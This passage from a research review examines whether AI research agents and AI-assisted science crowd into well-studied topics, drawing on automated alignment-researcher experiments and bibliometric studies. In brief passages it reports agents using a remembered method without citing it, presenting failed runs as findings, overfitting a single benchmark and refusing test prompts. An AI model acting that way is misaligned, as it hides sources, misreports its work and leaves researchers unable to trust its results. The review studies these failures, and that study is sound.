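The clearest sign that exposure mattered comes from GPT-6 Astra, which searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO without mentioning the source. Owen and Bye believe Astra's score came mostly from memory. Fable 5.1 probably also knew of the SDPO paper and tried to implement the method, but abandoned it after several poor results. The change it then presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score.

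The test in which Fable 5 had the paper is more informative because the model stayed the same. Even with the paper, it didn't match the original result, so ignorance of SDPO can't have been its only problem; it also struggled to make the idea work.

The test did not include a newer model that had never seen the method. Including one would make it possible to compare old and new models on equal terms, and then to see how much the paper helps each. Epoch plans to repeat the test, and using a paper published after the newest models finished training would fill this gap.

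Other tests suggest that general ability matters. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on speeding up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. In the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time it took to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made only shallow changes, while Fable 5 introduced new ideas.

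These comparisons don't fully control for exposure either, because newer models may know more tricks for such tasks. But in both cases the task and the published literature were the same for every model, and the stronger model got further. Fable 5's new ideas on the image classifier also make its failure in Epoch's test look less like a fixed limit on its creativity.

Anthropic's restrictions may also help explain that failure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that independent testers found that the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Sol's 15% is probably the better guide to what a model of that generation could do without seeing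 the method first.

Overall, I'd not read the results as a measurement of how much prior exposure is worth.

 

### Two research questions with no published answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly. They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power and full access to the web.

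The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the researchers had started with. So the agents could think of sensible approaches to a question whose answer nobody had published.

Afterward, the agents rejected promising ideas on the basis of small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then, with about 110 hours left, committed to arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

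A larger literature would probably not have prevented this, since the agents made limited use of the one they had. The agents' papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the researchers' own papers cited 52 and 69. The agents lacked judgement about when a test was strong enough and when to start again.

People may rarely write that judgement down. Published papers usually describe the approach that worked and leave out the weeks spent on approaches that didn't. Kirgis and colleagues suggest, relatedly, that the agents used their time poorly because they learned from human writing but can do far more in an hour than a person can. If the missing text is about how to do research, agents would be at a disadvantage on jailbreaks as well as on latent knowledge. A benchmark would hide the disadvantage on jailbreaks, because an agent needs less judgement when it has a score to raise.

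Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a repeat of the tabular-data test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so those failures were not unique to Opus 4.8.

### Reused ideas in everyday research

Epoch has also tested newer models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and writing short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6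 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This fits the worry that agents depend on what others have written, although much ordinary human research also reuses ideas.

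Anthropic instead distinguishes incremental work from major paradigm shifts, and says Claude can handle the work between those shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is similarly confident that AI will automate much of what is already known, but he finds little evidence that it can produce paradigm-shifting insights.

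However, incremental work isn't limited to well-studied problems. Measuring how well a known oversight method works as models improve is fairly incremental, even though few people have done it. Interpretability, on the other hand, has hundreds of papers and may still need a new paradigm. If Anthropic is right about where Claude struggles, agents could be useful on some sparsely studied problems and disappointing on some popular ones.

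A direct test would vary the literature and keep the problem the same. Researchers could adapt Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment by training two otherwise identical models, leaving the papers on one research topic out of the second model's training data. Both models would then work on that topic with the same tools and the same test. Repeating the comparison with and without access to the deleted papers would show how far reading them can make up for not having trained on them. Training large models twice is expensive, but a developer could start with small ones and a narrow topic.

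## What do automated alignment researchers try when they choose for themselves?

When agents can pick their own methods, they tend to pick similar ones. This happened in two Anthropic experiments on alignment problems, in which researchers logged and sorted the ideas the agents tried. The experiments point to different conclusions about whether this similarity does any harm.

### Nine agents on one problem

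Wen and colleagues gave their AARs the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The AARs had to train a strong student model on a weak teacher model's judgements of which of two chat responses was better, and those judgements were often wrong. The teacher was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was eight times as large. A separate server returned the share of the performance gap that the AARs had recovered.

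Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel in isolated workspaces, sharing code and posting findings to a forum. Nobody told them what steps to follow. Before the agents started, two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

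The agents' methods worked less well in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding. Another recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system. The result improved by half a point, which could have been noise.

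The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine, which received no suggestions, soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from labels it predicted itself. This team improved more slowly and finished lower than the first, but still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

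At least some of the narrowness was there before any agent had seen a result, so it can't all have come from agents reading each other's findings and copying what worked. When Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, self-training dominated that pool too. Drawing more ideas and having models check and debate them made the pool more varied, but didn't fix the problem.

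### Measuring variety with idea entropy

To track variety over time, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over those families:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Nine agents can't score higher than that. If seven of them use self-training and the other two each try something else, the entropy is

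H = (7/9) × log₂(9/7) + 2 × (1/9) × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.99 bits

which is about the same as an even split between two families. If all nine use self-training, it is zero.

Entropy measures only how spread out the ideas are. Nine agents copying nine famous papers would score 3.17 bits, while nine agents exploring one idea that nobody had tried would score zero. The score also depends on how finely someone divides the ideas into families. To find out whether agents favour well-studied approaches, we need to know which families they choose.

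### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten alignment failures in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the literature survey and the team's leaderboard, searched the web and ranked a few candidate methods. It wrote up its top choice as a short paper citing at least five earlier works, then trained the model and submitted it for scoring.

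The score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of them, which discouraged agents from tuning to a single test. When the researchers instead scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a held-out one, and it made the model worse on another.

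When the agents had several benchmarks to satisfy, they found methods that improved on the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

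Across all the runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, but most of the methods for any one failure were similar. For sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. For jailbreaks, the agents combined extra safety training with editing the internal direction that controls refusals.

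Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. The sycophancy methods, for example, built on a 2023 paper that reduced sycophancy with synthetic data. Most teams settled on one mechanism partway through, but agents working on a few failures, including privacy violations and reward hacking, kept exploring until the end.

### Did the literature cause the convergence?

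The experiment gave the agents other reasons to converge. They had to read a survey of earlier methods and cite five of those methods, which steered them toward published work. Training runs lasted only half an hour, which left little time for reinforcement learning, and the agents rarely tried it.

The popular methods also worked. In another test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted one team to plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but let it build any data it chose. That team closed 4.5% of the gap. A team that could also use self-distillation, which keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7%, and a team with no restrictions closed 26.4%. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it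 scored better, so they were not just repeating the most familiar method.

The most direct evidence about the literature comes from removing parts of the set-up. The researchers repeated the sycophancy experiment four ways and compared the best result among the first 150 scored methods in each version.

| Literature review | Web access | Shared findings | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
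| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Among agents without web access, those with the review closed almost nine percentage points more of the gap than those without it. This suggests that agents make real use of a literature when they have one. But each row of the table is a single run, and the researchers saw larger differences between repeated runs of the same set-up. Agents with the review also did better without the web than with it, which is hard to explain except by chance.

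Even a reliable nine-point difference wouldn't settle whether automated research would neglect problems with little prior literature. Opus 4.8 had probably learned much of the sycophancy literature in training, so even the team without a review could draw on it. Nobody has compared teams with and without a review on latent knowledge, where librarian agents would find much less to summarise and the model would know less to begin with.

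Agents also drift toward familiar ideas when they have no survey to read. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a model and keep any edit that improves a score. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 kept changing different lines of code throughout 300 rounds, but its edits became less varied in kind. Their entropy over nine kinds of change fell from about 2.5 bits to 1.7.

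Its descriptions of those edits also grew closer to published work. He and colleagues compared each description with 1.1 million abstracts of machine learning papers, and the average similarity to the nearest abstract rose from 0.60 to 0.72. They warn that this doesn't prove the model was retrieving ideas from its training data, because a new idea can be described in standard vocabulary. The measure also agreed only moderately with people's judgements of novelty.

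### Requiring new ideas

If agents choose familiar methods only by default, asking for unfamiliar ones should change what they choose. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy and power seeking. Before an agent could train anything, another Claude model searched the web for similar work and rated how surprising the agent's idea would be to a researcher who knew the literature. It rejected any idea that scored 60 or less out of 100. An agent whose idea was rejected lost that round but could try again any number of times.

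Afterwards, three Claude models rated how surprising the winning methods and the ideas people had proposed were, and how much they differed from earlier work. A score in the 20s or 30s means a close variant or an obvious combination of known techniques. A score in the 60s or 70s means a method that most researchers would not think to try, or one that differs substantially from its nearest predecessor.

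| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, no judge | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with judge | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Effect of the judge on the benchmark score | Higher | About the same |
| Effect of the judge on safety in the audit | Worse | Much better |

The audit used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to another over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. The agents never optimised for the audit, so it is a better guide to whether a method works in general. The more novel method made the model far safer than the ordinary winner had on power seeking, but barely safer than no training on sycophancy.

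So the agents could produce less obvious ideas, and those ideas sometimes worked better. It is harder to say how much more original they were, because the model that approved the ideas was also one of the three that later rated them, and an agent with unlimited attempts could learn to write proposals that this model would approve. The researchers also tested only two failures.

The results for human ideas count against the idea that conventional thinking is a weakness of AI in particular. The human ideas came from researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, yet their ideas were no more novel than the agents' ordinary winners. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea had the same core. Both used the model's own honest answers as examples to train it to give the same answer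 under pressure as it does without pressure.

The agents' best methods outscored the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people submitted any. That comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise around 150 methods per failure while each person had to submit an idea without trying it.

### Do different starting points help?

Wen and colleagues found that the team with nine different directions learned faster and finished higher. But when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, the two groups did about equally well. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which tested older models on machine learning research problems, also found that supplying extra ideas did not reliably help, whether people or AI systems had written them.

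In most of those 30 runs, all five agents in a team started from the same human idea, so the runs tested the value of a human idea rather than of variety. A smaller test on jailbreaks compared teams with no human ideas, teams that shared a single idea, and teams whose five agents each got a different idea, with seven runs of each. The teams with no human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

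Giving agents five different ideas kept their methods more varied only briefly. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families, for which the maximum entropy is 3 bits, and measured the entropy of a moving window of eleven methods. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a team stayed varied. Wen and colleagues' directions did keep the agents' entropy up, so their comparison comes closer to testing that.

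The kind of guidance may also matter. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves an agent free to find out what works. Chen and colleagues' agents instead received a complete proposal and permission to abandon it if something else clearly did better. Wen and colleagues had found that committing in advance to specific ideas written by Claude led to much worse results. The human ideas in Chen and colleagues' experiment did no such harm, but they did not help either.

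They also studied different kinds of problem. Sycophancy and jailbreaks already have methods that work fairly well, so a team that quickly settles on one loses little. On weak-to-strong supervision, two researchers got no higher than 0.23 with published methods, and there was more to gain by looking elsewhere. *FML-bench* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found that always building on the best result so far tended to work better when improvements were easy to find, while broader searches tended to work better when improvements were scarce. Across all the tasks, though, agents with more varied solutions did not score better.

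If that pattern holds for alignment, narrow search would do the least harm on well-studied problems and the most on problems where nobody has yet found a good approach. Problems with little prior literature are more likely to lack a good approach. This extrapolation is plausible, but *FML-bench* did not sort its tasks by the size of their literature.

Wen and colleagues' result could also simply be due to chance. They ran one team of nine agents under each condition, and a lucky discovery by one agent could have raised its whole team's score. Chen and colleagues' null result comes from many more runs.

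In both studies, sharing results probably leads agents to try similar approaches. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents started with different approaches but converged on the same pretrained model as a shared leaderboard showed it winning. The entropy of the configurations they tried fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to about 3.8 when the system reserved part of the budget for unfamiliar options. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the team whose members could not see one another's findings scored lowest of the four, so a laboratory that cut off communication to preserve variety might lose more than it gained.

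### Variety as insurance

The largest study of the question comes from outside alignment. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the machine learning competition site Kaggle. They measured how varied each agent's plans were by calculating the entropy of the model types it planned to train in its first five ideas. Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

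Much of that correlation could come from differences between models. The agents formed two clusters, stronger models with varied plans and weaker models with narrower ones, so ability might explain both the variety and the medals. But stronger models don't always produce more varied ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that stronger, highly aligned models produce better individual ideas but add less variety as they produce more of them.

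So the researchers also changed the variety of ideas directly. They ran one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks, both with its usual instructions, which ask for varied ideas, and with instructions to produce similar ones. Asking for similar ideas lowered the share of attempts that won a medal from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search procedure and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other.

About half of the drop came from two tasks, both of which involved converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with varied ideas occasionally tried T5 and failed too, but they had something else to submit. In this experiment, variety helped mainly by giving agents alternatives when they could not get an idea to work. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that benefit to shrink as agents become better programmers,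 and think variety may then matter more for finding good ideas.

This kind of insurance would be useful on a problem like latent knowledge, where nobody knows which approach will work. But failures on MLE-bench are quickly apparent, because the program crashes or the score is poor. Without a trusted score, a team could try five approaches and have no way to tell which to keep.

### What the score can miss

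Chen and colleagues also looked for a link between variety and success within their ten main runs and found none. Idea entropy stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. However, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before many of them had settled on one mechanism.

However, they were comparing variety with the score the agents were trying to raise. He et al. give a reason to look at other tests too. By round 300, the improvements their agents reported were at least twice as large as those on separate tests of the same ability. This gap grew as the range of edits narrowed.

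They then changed the system to favour kinds of edit that the agent had rarely used and to reject proposals that closely resembled recent ones. The agent's own score still improved by about 99% of the original gain. The share of the gain that carried over to tests that no part of the system had seen rose from 41% to 67%. Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, had little effect.

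In another control, the researchers drew edits at random from the agent's first batch of suggestions instead of letting it adapt. These edits raised the main score only about half as much as the adaptive agent did. But on the separate audit tests, their average gain on each task was at least 80% of the adaptive agent's. Here too, much of the extra progress from adapting was specific to the main test.

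Chen and colleagues' power-seeking result fits this pattern, since the more novel method did about as well on the benchmarks and much better in the audit. Their sycophancy result contradicts it. Variety may well improve methods in ways the main score doesn't capture, but the only evidence from alignment problems is these two conflicting results.

### People chose the problems

All of these results are about the methods agents choose, because people had already chosen the problems. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, since without one their agents would have had no score to improve. The 98% figure therefore describes how agents approach sycophancy, not whether they would have chosen to study it.

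In one part of Chen and colleagues' work, the agents had something a little closer to a choice of problem. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and could decide which to concentrate on. The scoring discouraged them from specialising, because a method that improved only one behaviour could earn at most a tenth of the credit.

Progress was still uneven. On the audit's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the best score for sexual content fell from 5.86 to 3.25, while the best score for misinformation fell only from 7.02 to 6.16. Of the 340 models the researchers scored, 135 had become more willing to give harmful help, but only six had become worse at admitting uncertainty. These differences might reflect what the agents chose to work on, or some behaviours might be harder to change. The agents had a score for every problem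 on the list and could not add problems of their own.

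## Does AI-assisted science crowd into well-studied topics?

People chose the problems in the AAR experiments, but scientists who use AI choose their own topics, and there are now enough of them to compare their topics with those of other scientists. One study of 41 million papers found that natural scientists who use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics than those who don't. Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether science as a whole has narrowed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

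### Papers that use AI cover less ground

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to classify papers by whether they used AI as a research method, based on their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 papers that did, 0.75% of the total, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

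To measure breadth, the researchers used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on related subjects lie close together. For a sample of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, they calculated

c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where c is the centre of the sample and KE, the "knowledge extent", is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each discipline, compared the two samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one is more likely to include an unusual paper.

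The median knowledge extent of the AI papers, meaning the range of topics they covered, was 4.63% smaller than that of non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers were also spread less evenly across the topics they covered.

The narrowing doesn't come from AI papers inspiring a narrower range of later work. Papers that cite the same AI paper are actually spread about 3% more widely than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. But they cite one another less. If n papers cite the same original and there are k citations among them, their engagement is

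EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Engagement is the share of possible citations among a group of papers that were actually made. Ten papers could make 45 citations among themselves, so nine actual citations would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

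They also suspect duplicated effort, because the most similar pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much closer together than the most similar pairs that did. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and the most similar pairs in a larger group will usually be closer together.

Citations to AI papers are more concentrated too. Their Gini coefficient was 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The coefficient is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper receives them all. About 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations.

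Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers a year, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in which scientists take up AI.

### What draws AI to a topic

The study's preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), discusses why AI might be more common in some topics than others. The researchers sorted the papers they studied into 1,883 topics and looked for characteristics that predicted the share of papers using AI.

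| Characteristic of the topic | Correlation with AI use |
|---|---|
| Citations to its non-AI papers | Below 0.1 |
| How far its non-AI papers changed the direction of research | Below 0.1 |
| Priority given by funders | Below 0.1 |
| Availability of data, 1980–2014 | 0.24 |
| Availability of data, 2015–2022 | 0.36 |
| Availability of data, since 2023 | 0.43 |

So AI use wasn't concentrated in topics that were already influential or well funded, but it was increasingly concentrated in topics with plenty of data. The researchers also considered whether AI papers belong to a separate set of topics that happen to suit AI, but rejected this because non-AI papers cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do. However, over 99% of the papers in the study don't use AI, so we would expect most of the citations to come from them anyway.

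The measure of data availability is rough. It counts how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in a topic's titles and abstracts, and that count could also be high because researchers on the topic do a lot of statistics. Even the highest correlation, 0.43, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in AI use between topics. AI papers still covered a narrower range than non-AI papers when the researchers compared them within groups of topics that had similar amounts of data, so something besides data availability must contribute to the narrowing.

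None of these tests counted how many papers already existed on a topic. Topics with a lot of data often have a large literature, but not always. People have written a great deal about the origin of life, where data are scarce, while a new telescope can produce a huge dataset that few people have written about. The study is therefore much better evidence that AI-assisted research concentrates on data-rich topics than that it concentrates on topics with a large literature. The citation test comes closest to measuring whether a topic was already popular, and it showed almost no relationship.

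### Does AI cause the narrowing?

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who take up AI may have worked on a narrower range of topics to begin with. The study also leaves out computer science and mathematics, because it examined how other fields use AI rather than how researchers develop it. Most alignment research would fall within those excluded fields.

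The AI in the study is mostly older machine learning. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are mainly used on images. These tools need data but don't influence what their users find interesting. The researchers repeated the main analyses on 4.8 million papers published since the start of 2023 and got consistent results, though the evidence for this period is more preliminary. They counted AI use only if it showed in the title or abstract, so a scientist who asked a chatbot for research ideas and didn't mention it there would count as not using AI.

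More fundamentally, the 4.63% shows that AI papers cover less ground than other papers, not that science covers less ground than it would without AI. Papers that use electron microscopes would probably also cover less ground than a random sample of all other papers, but that wouldn't show that microscopes had made science narrower. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so a large overall loss would be surprising.

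*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration using a different measure. The study classified 227 million works in 46 fields, this time including computer science, by whether the abstract described an AI method. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among the rest. The gap was smaller in a handful of fields, including computer science. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported no method, but "other methods" includes everything from interviews to microscopes, so this doesn't settle whether papers using some other single kind of tool would be as concentrated as AI papers.

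A narrower range of topics doesn't necessarily mean less original papers. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel combinations of existing ideas and more citations. It is also unclear how much a narrower range matters. Hao and colleagues report in the notes to their preprint that a subfield's breadth had almost no correlation with how often its papers were cited or how far they changed the direction of research. They take this as a sign that breadth does no harm, but it also provides no evidence that narrower subfields do worse.

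### Whole fields since ChatGPT

If language models were making science narrower, we might expect whole fields to change after 2022. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a change in the full texts of 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025.

They listed the scientific terms in each paper and calculated how often each one appeared as a share of the total. They then compared random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

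d(P, Q) = √[½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of term i in the two papers and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The distance is 0 if both papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If each paper uses two terms equally often and they share one of them, the distance is about 0.71. The researchers defined a discipline's topic diversity as the average distance between its papers.

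Topic diversity stayed nearly flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell throughout the period, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the whole field concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. People can evidently crowd into popular topics without using language models, as the counts of alignment papers also suggest.

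Papers in the health and life sciences became more alike much faster after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard passages about licensing, data sharing and each author's contribution, which more journals now require. When the researchers removed 105 such stock terms, most of the increase in similarity disappeared. A small increase remained and was steeper after 2022 than before, but it was not statistically significant.

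These results make a sudden, large narrowing unlikely, but they could easily miss a gradual one. The data include only three years after 2022, and many papers from those years report work that began before language models were much use for research. Mathematics is a particularly weak test, because its papers show hardly any of the changes in vocabulary that language models brought to other fields. If few mathematicians were using the models, we couldn't learn much about the models' effects from their choice of topics.

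Some evidence suggests that research is spreading out instead. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above the earlier trend. Papers in the major fields also became more evenly distributed across more than 3,000 topics. This second finding matters because individual scientists can widen their range while science as a whole narrows, for instance if biologists and chemists all start writing papers about the same AI tools.

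Scientists whose recent papers showed more signs of AI writing explored more than similar scientists whose papers showed few. They had already done so before 2023, but the gap grew afterward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adventurous scientists were more likely to take up language models and may then have become more adventurous by using them, but they can't separate the two effects.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found a less encouraging result for medicine. They analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science using a measure like knowledge extent, but with the average distance from the centre instead of the greatest. After ChatGPT's release, the range of medical research first expanded and then contracted. They attribute both changes to language models, but a comparison of years can't rule out other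 causes, such as researchers moving on from COVID-19.

### Similar topics or similar wording?

Most of these measures are based on the words in a paper, and language models change how people write. Two recent studies show that a change in wording is hard to distinguish from a change in topic.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 health informatics papers and used a classifier to identify those written with a language model's help. These papers dealt with fewer topics each and lay closer to the centre of those topics than other papers did, although their reference lists covered a wider range of subjects.

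This could mean that people who use language models choose more typical research questions, or that the models make their wording more typical. The researchers placed each paper using its title and abstract, which authors are especially likely to polish with AI. If a model replaced odd phrases in an unusual study's abstract with the field's standard ones, the paper would move toward the centre even though the research had not changed. Feng and colleagues similarly note that a paper can be close to a field's normal language and still contain a new method or result.

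Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, reported that papers increasingly contain passages that resemble recent work. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields, divided them into passages of about 160 words, and searched for close matches in 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. Because the comparison set was always the same size, the growth of the literature couldn't by itself produce more matches. The average share of a paper's text with a match rose from 0.432% in 2015–2020 to 1.343% in 2025. About a quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one matching passage.

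The researchers excluded copied phrases and then used a language model to find pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point. They found 139 such pairs in 2025, over five times the yearly average for 2015–2020. So the trend involves content as well as style. But the study didn't compare papers' main contributions, and a paper can repeat a familiar point in its introduction and still report something new.

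The rise also began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it is hard to attribute all of it to language models. Doron-Arad and Mossel think the models probably sped up an existing trend, but they say their study doesn't establish the cause.

### Why the measures disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Measure | Result |
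|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI papers and other papers | Distance from the centre to the furthest paper | 4.63% smaller for AI papers |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI papers and other papers | Share of papers on the five most common topics | About 20 points higher for AI papers in most fields |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Whole disciplines over time | Average distance between random pairs | Flat in physics and mathematics, falling in computer science |
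| Zheng and colleagues | Mostly biomedical research over time | Evenness of papers across topics | More even after 2022 |
| Bao and colleagues | Medicine over time | Average distance from the centre | Rose, then fell |
| Feng and colleagues | Papers written with and without AI help | Distance from the centre of a paper's own topics | Smaller with AI help |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Papers over time | Share of text resembling recent work | Tripled |

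AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing the field as a whole, because the other papers are still part of it. Similarly, papers can share more passages while covering the same range of topics. The results from Hao and colleagues and from Bekkerman and colleagues could therefore both be right. The results for medicine are harder to reconcile. Three of the studies follow biomedical research over roughly the same years, but one finds a contraction, another finds little change and the third finds a wider spread.

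Some of the measures would also miss the kind of neglect that matters here, in which a topic shrinks but doesn't disappear. Agent foundations had lost nearly all of its share of AI safety papers by 2025, falling to 0.6% in Silva and Oduro's counts, but a sample of 1,000 papers from that year would still include about six on it. If one of those six was the furthest paper from the centre, the knowledge extent could be as large as it was before the topic shrank.

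The average distance between pairs has a similar weakness. If a topic makes up 1% of a field, only about 2% of random pairs include a paper on it, so the topic could disappear with hardly any effect on the average. Physicists could therefore have abandoned several small problems even though topic diversity in physics stayed flat. Counting the papers and working hours that go into latent knowledge would be a better way to find out whether researchers are neglecting it.

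### From scientists with AI tools to agents that choose problems

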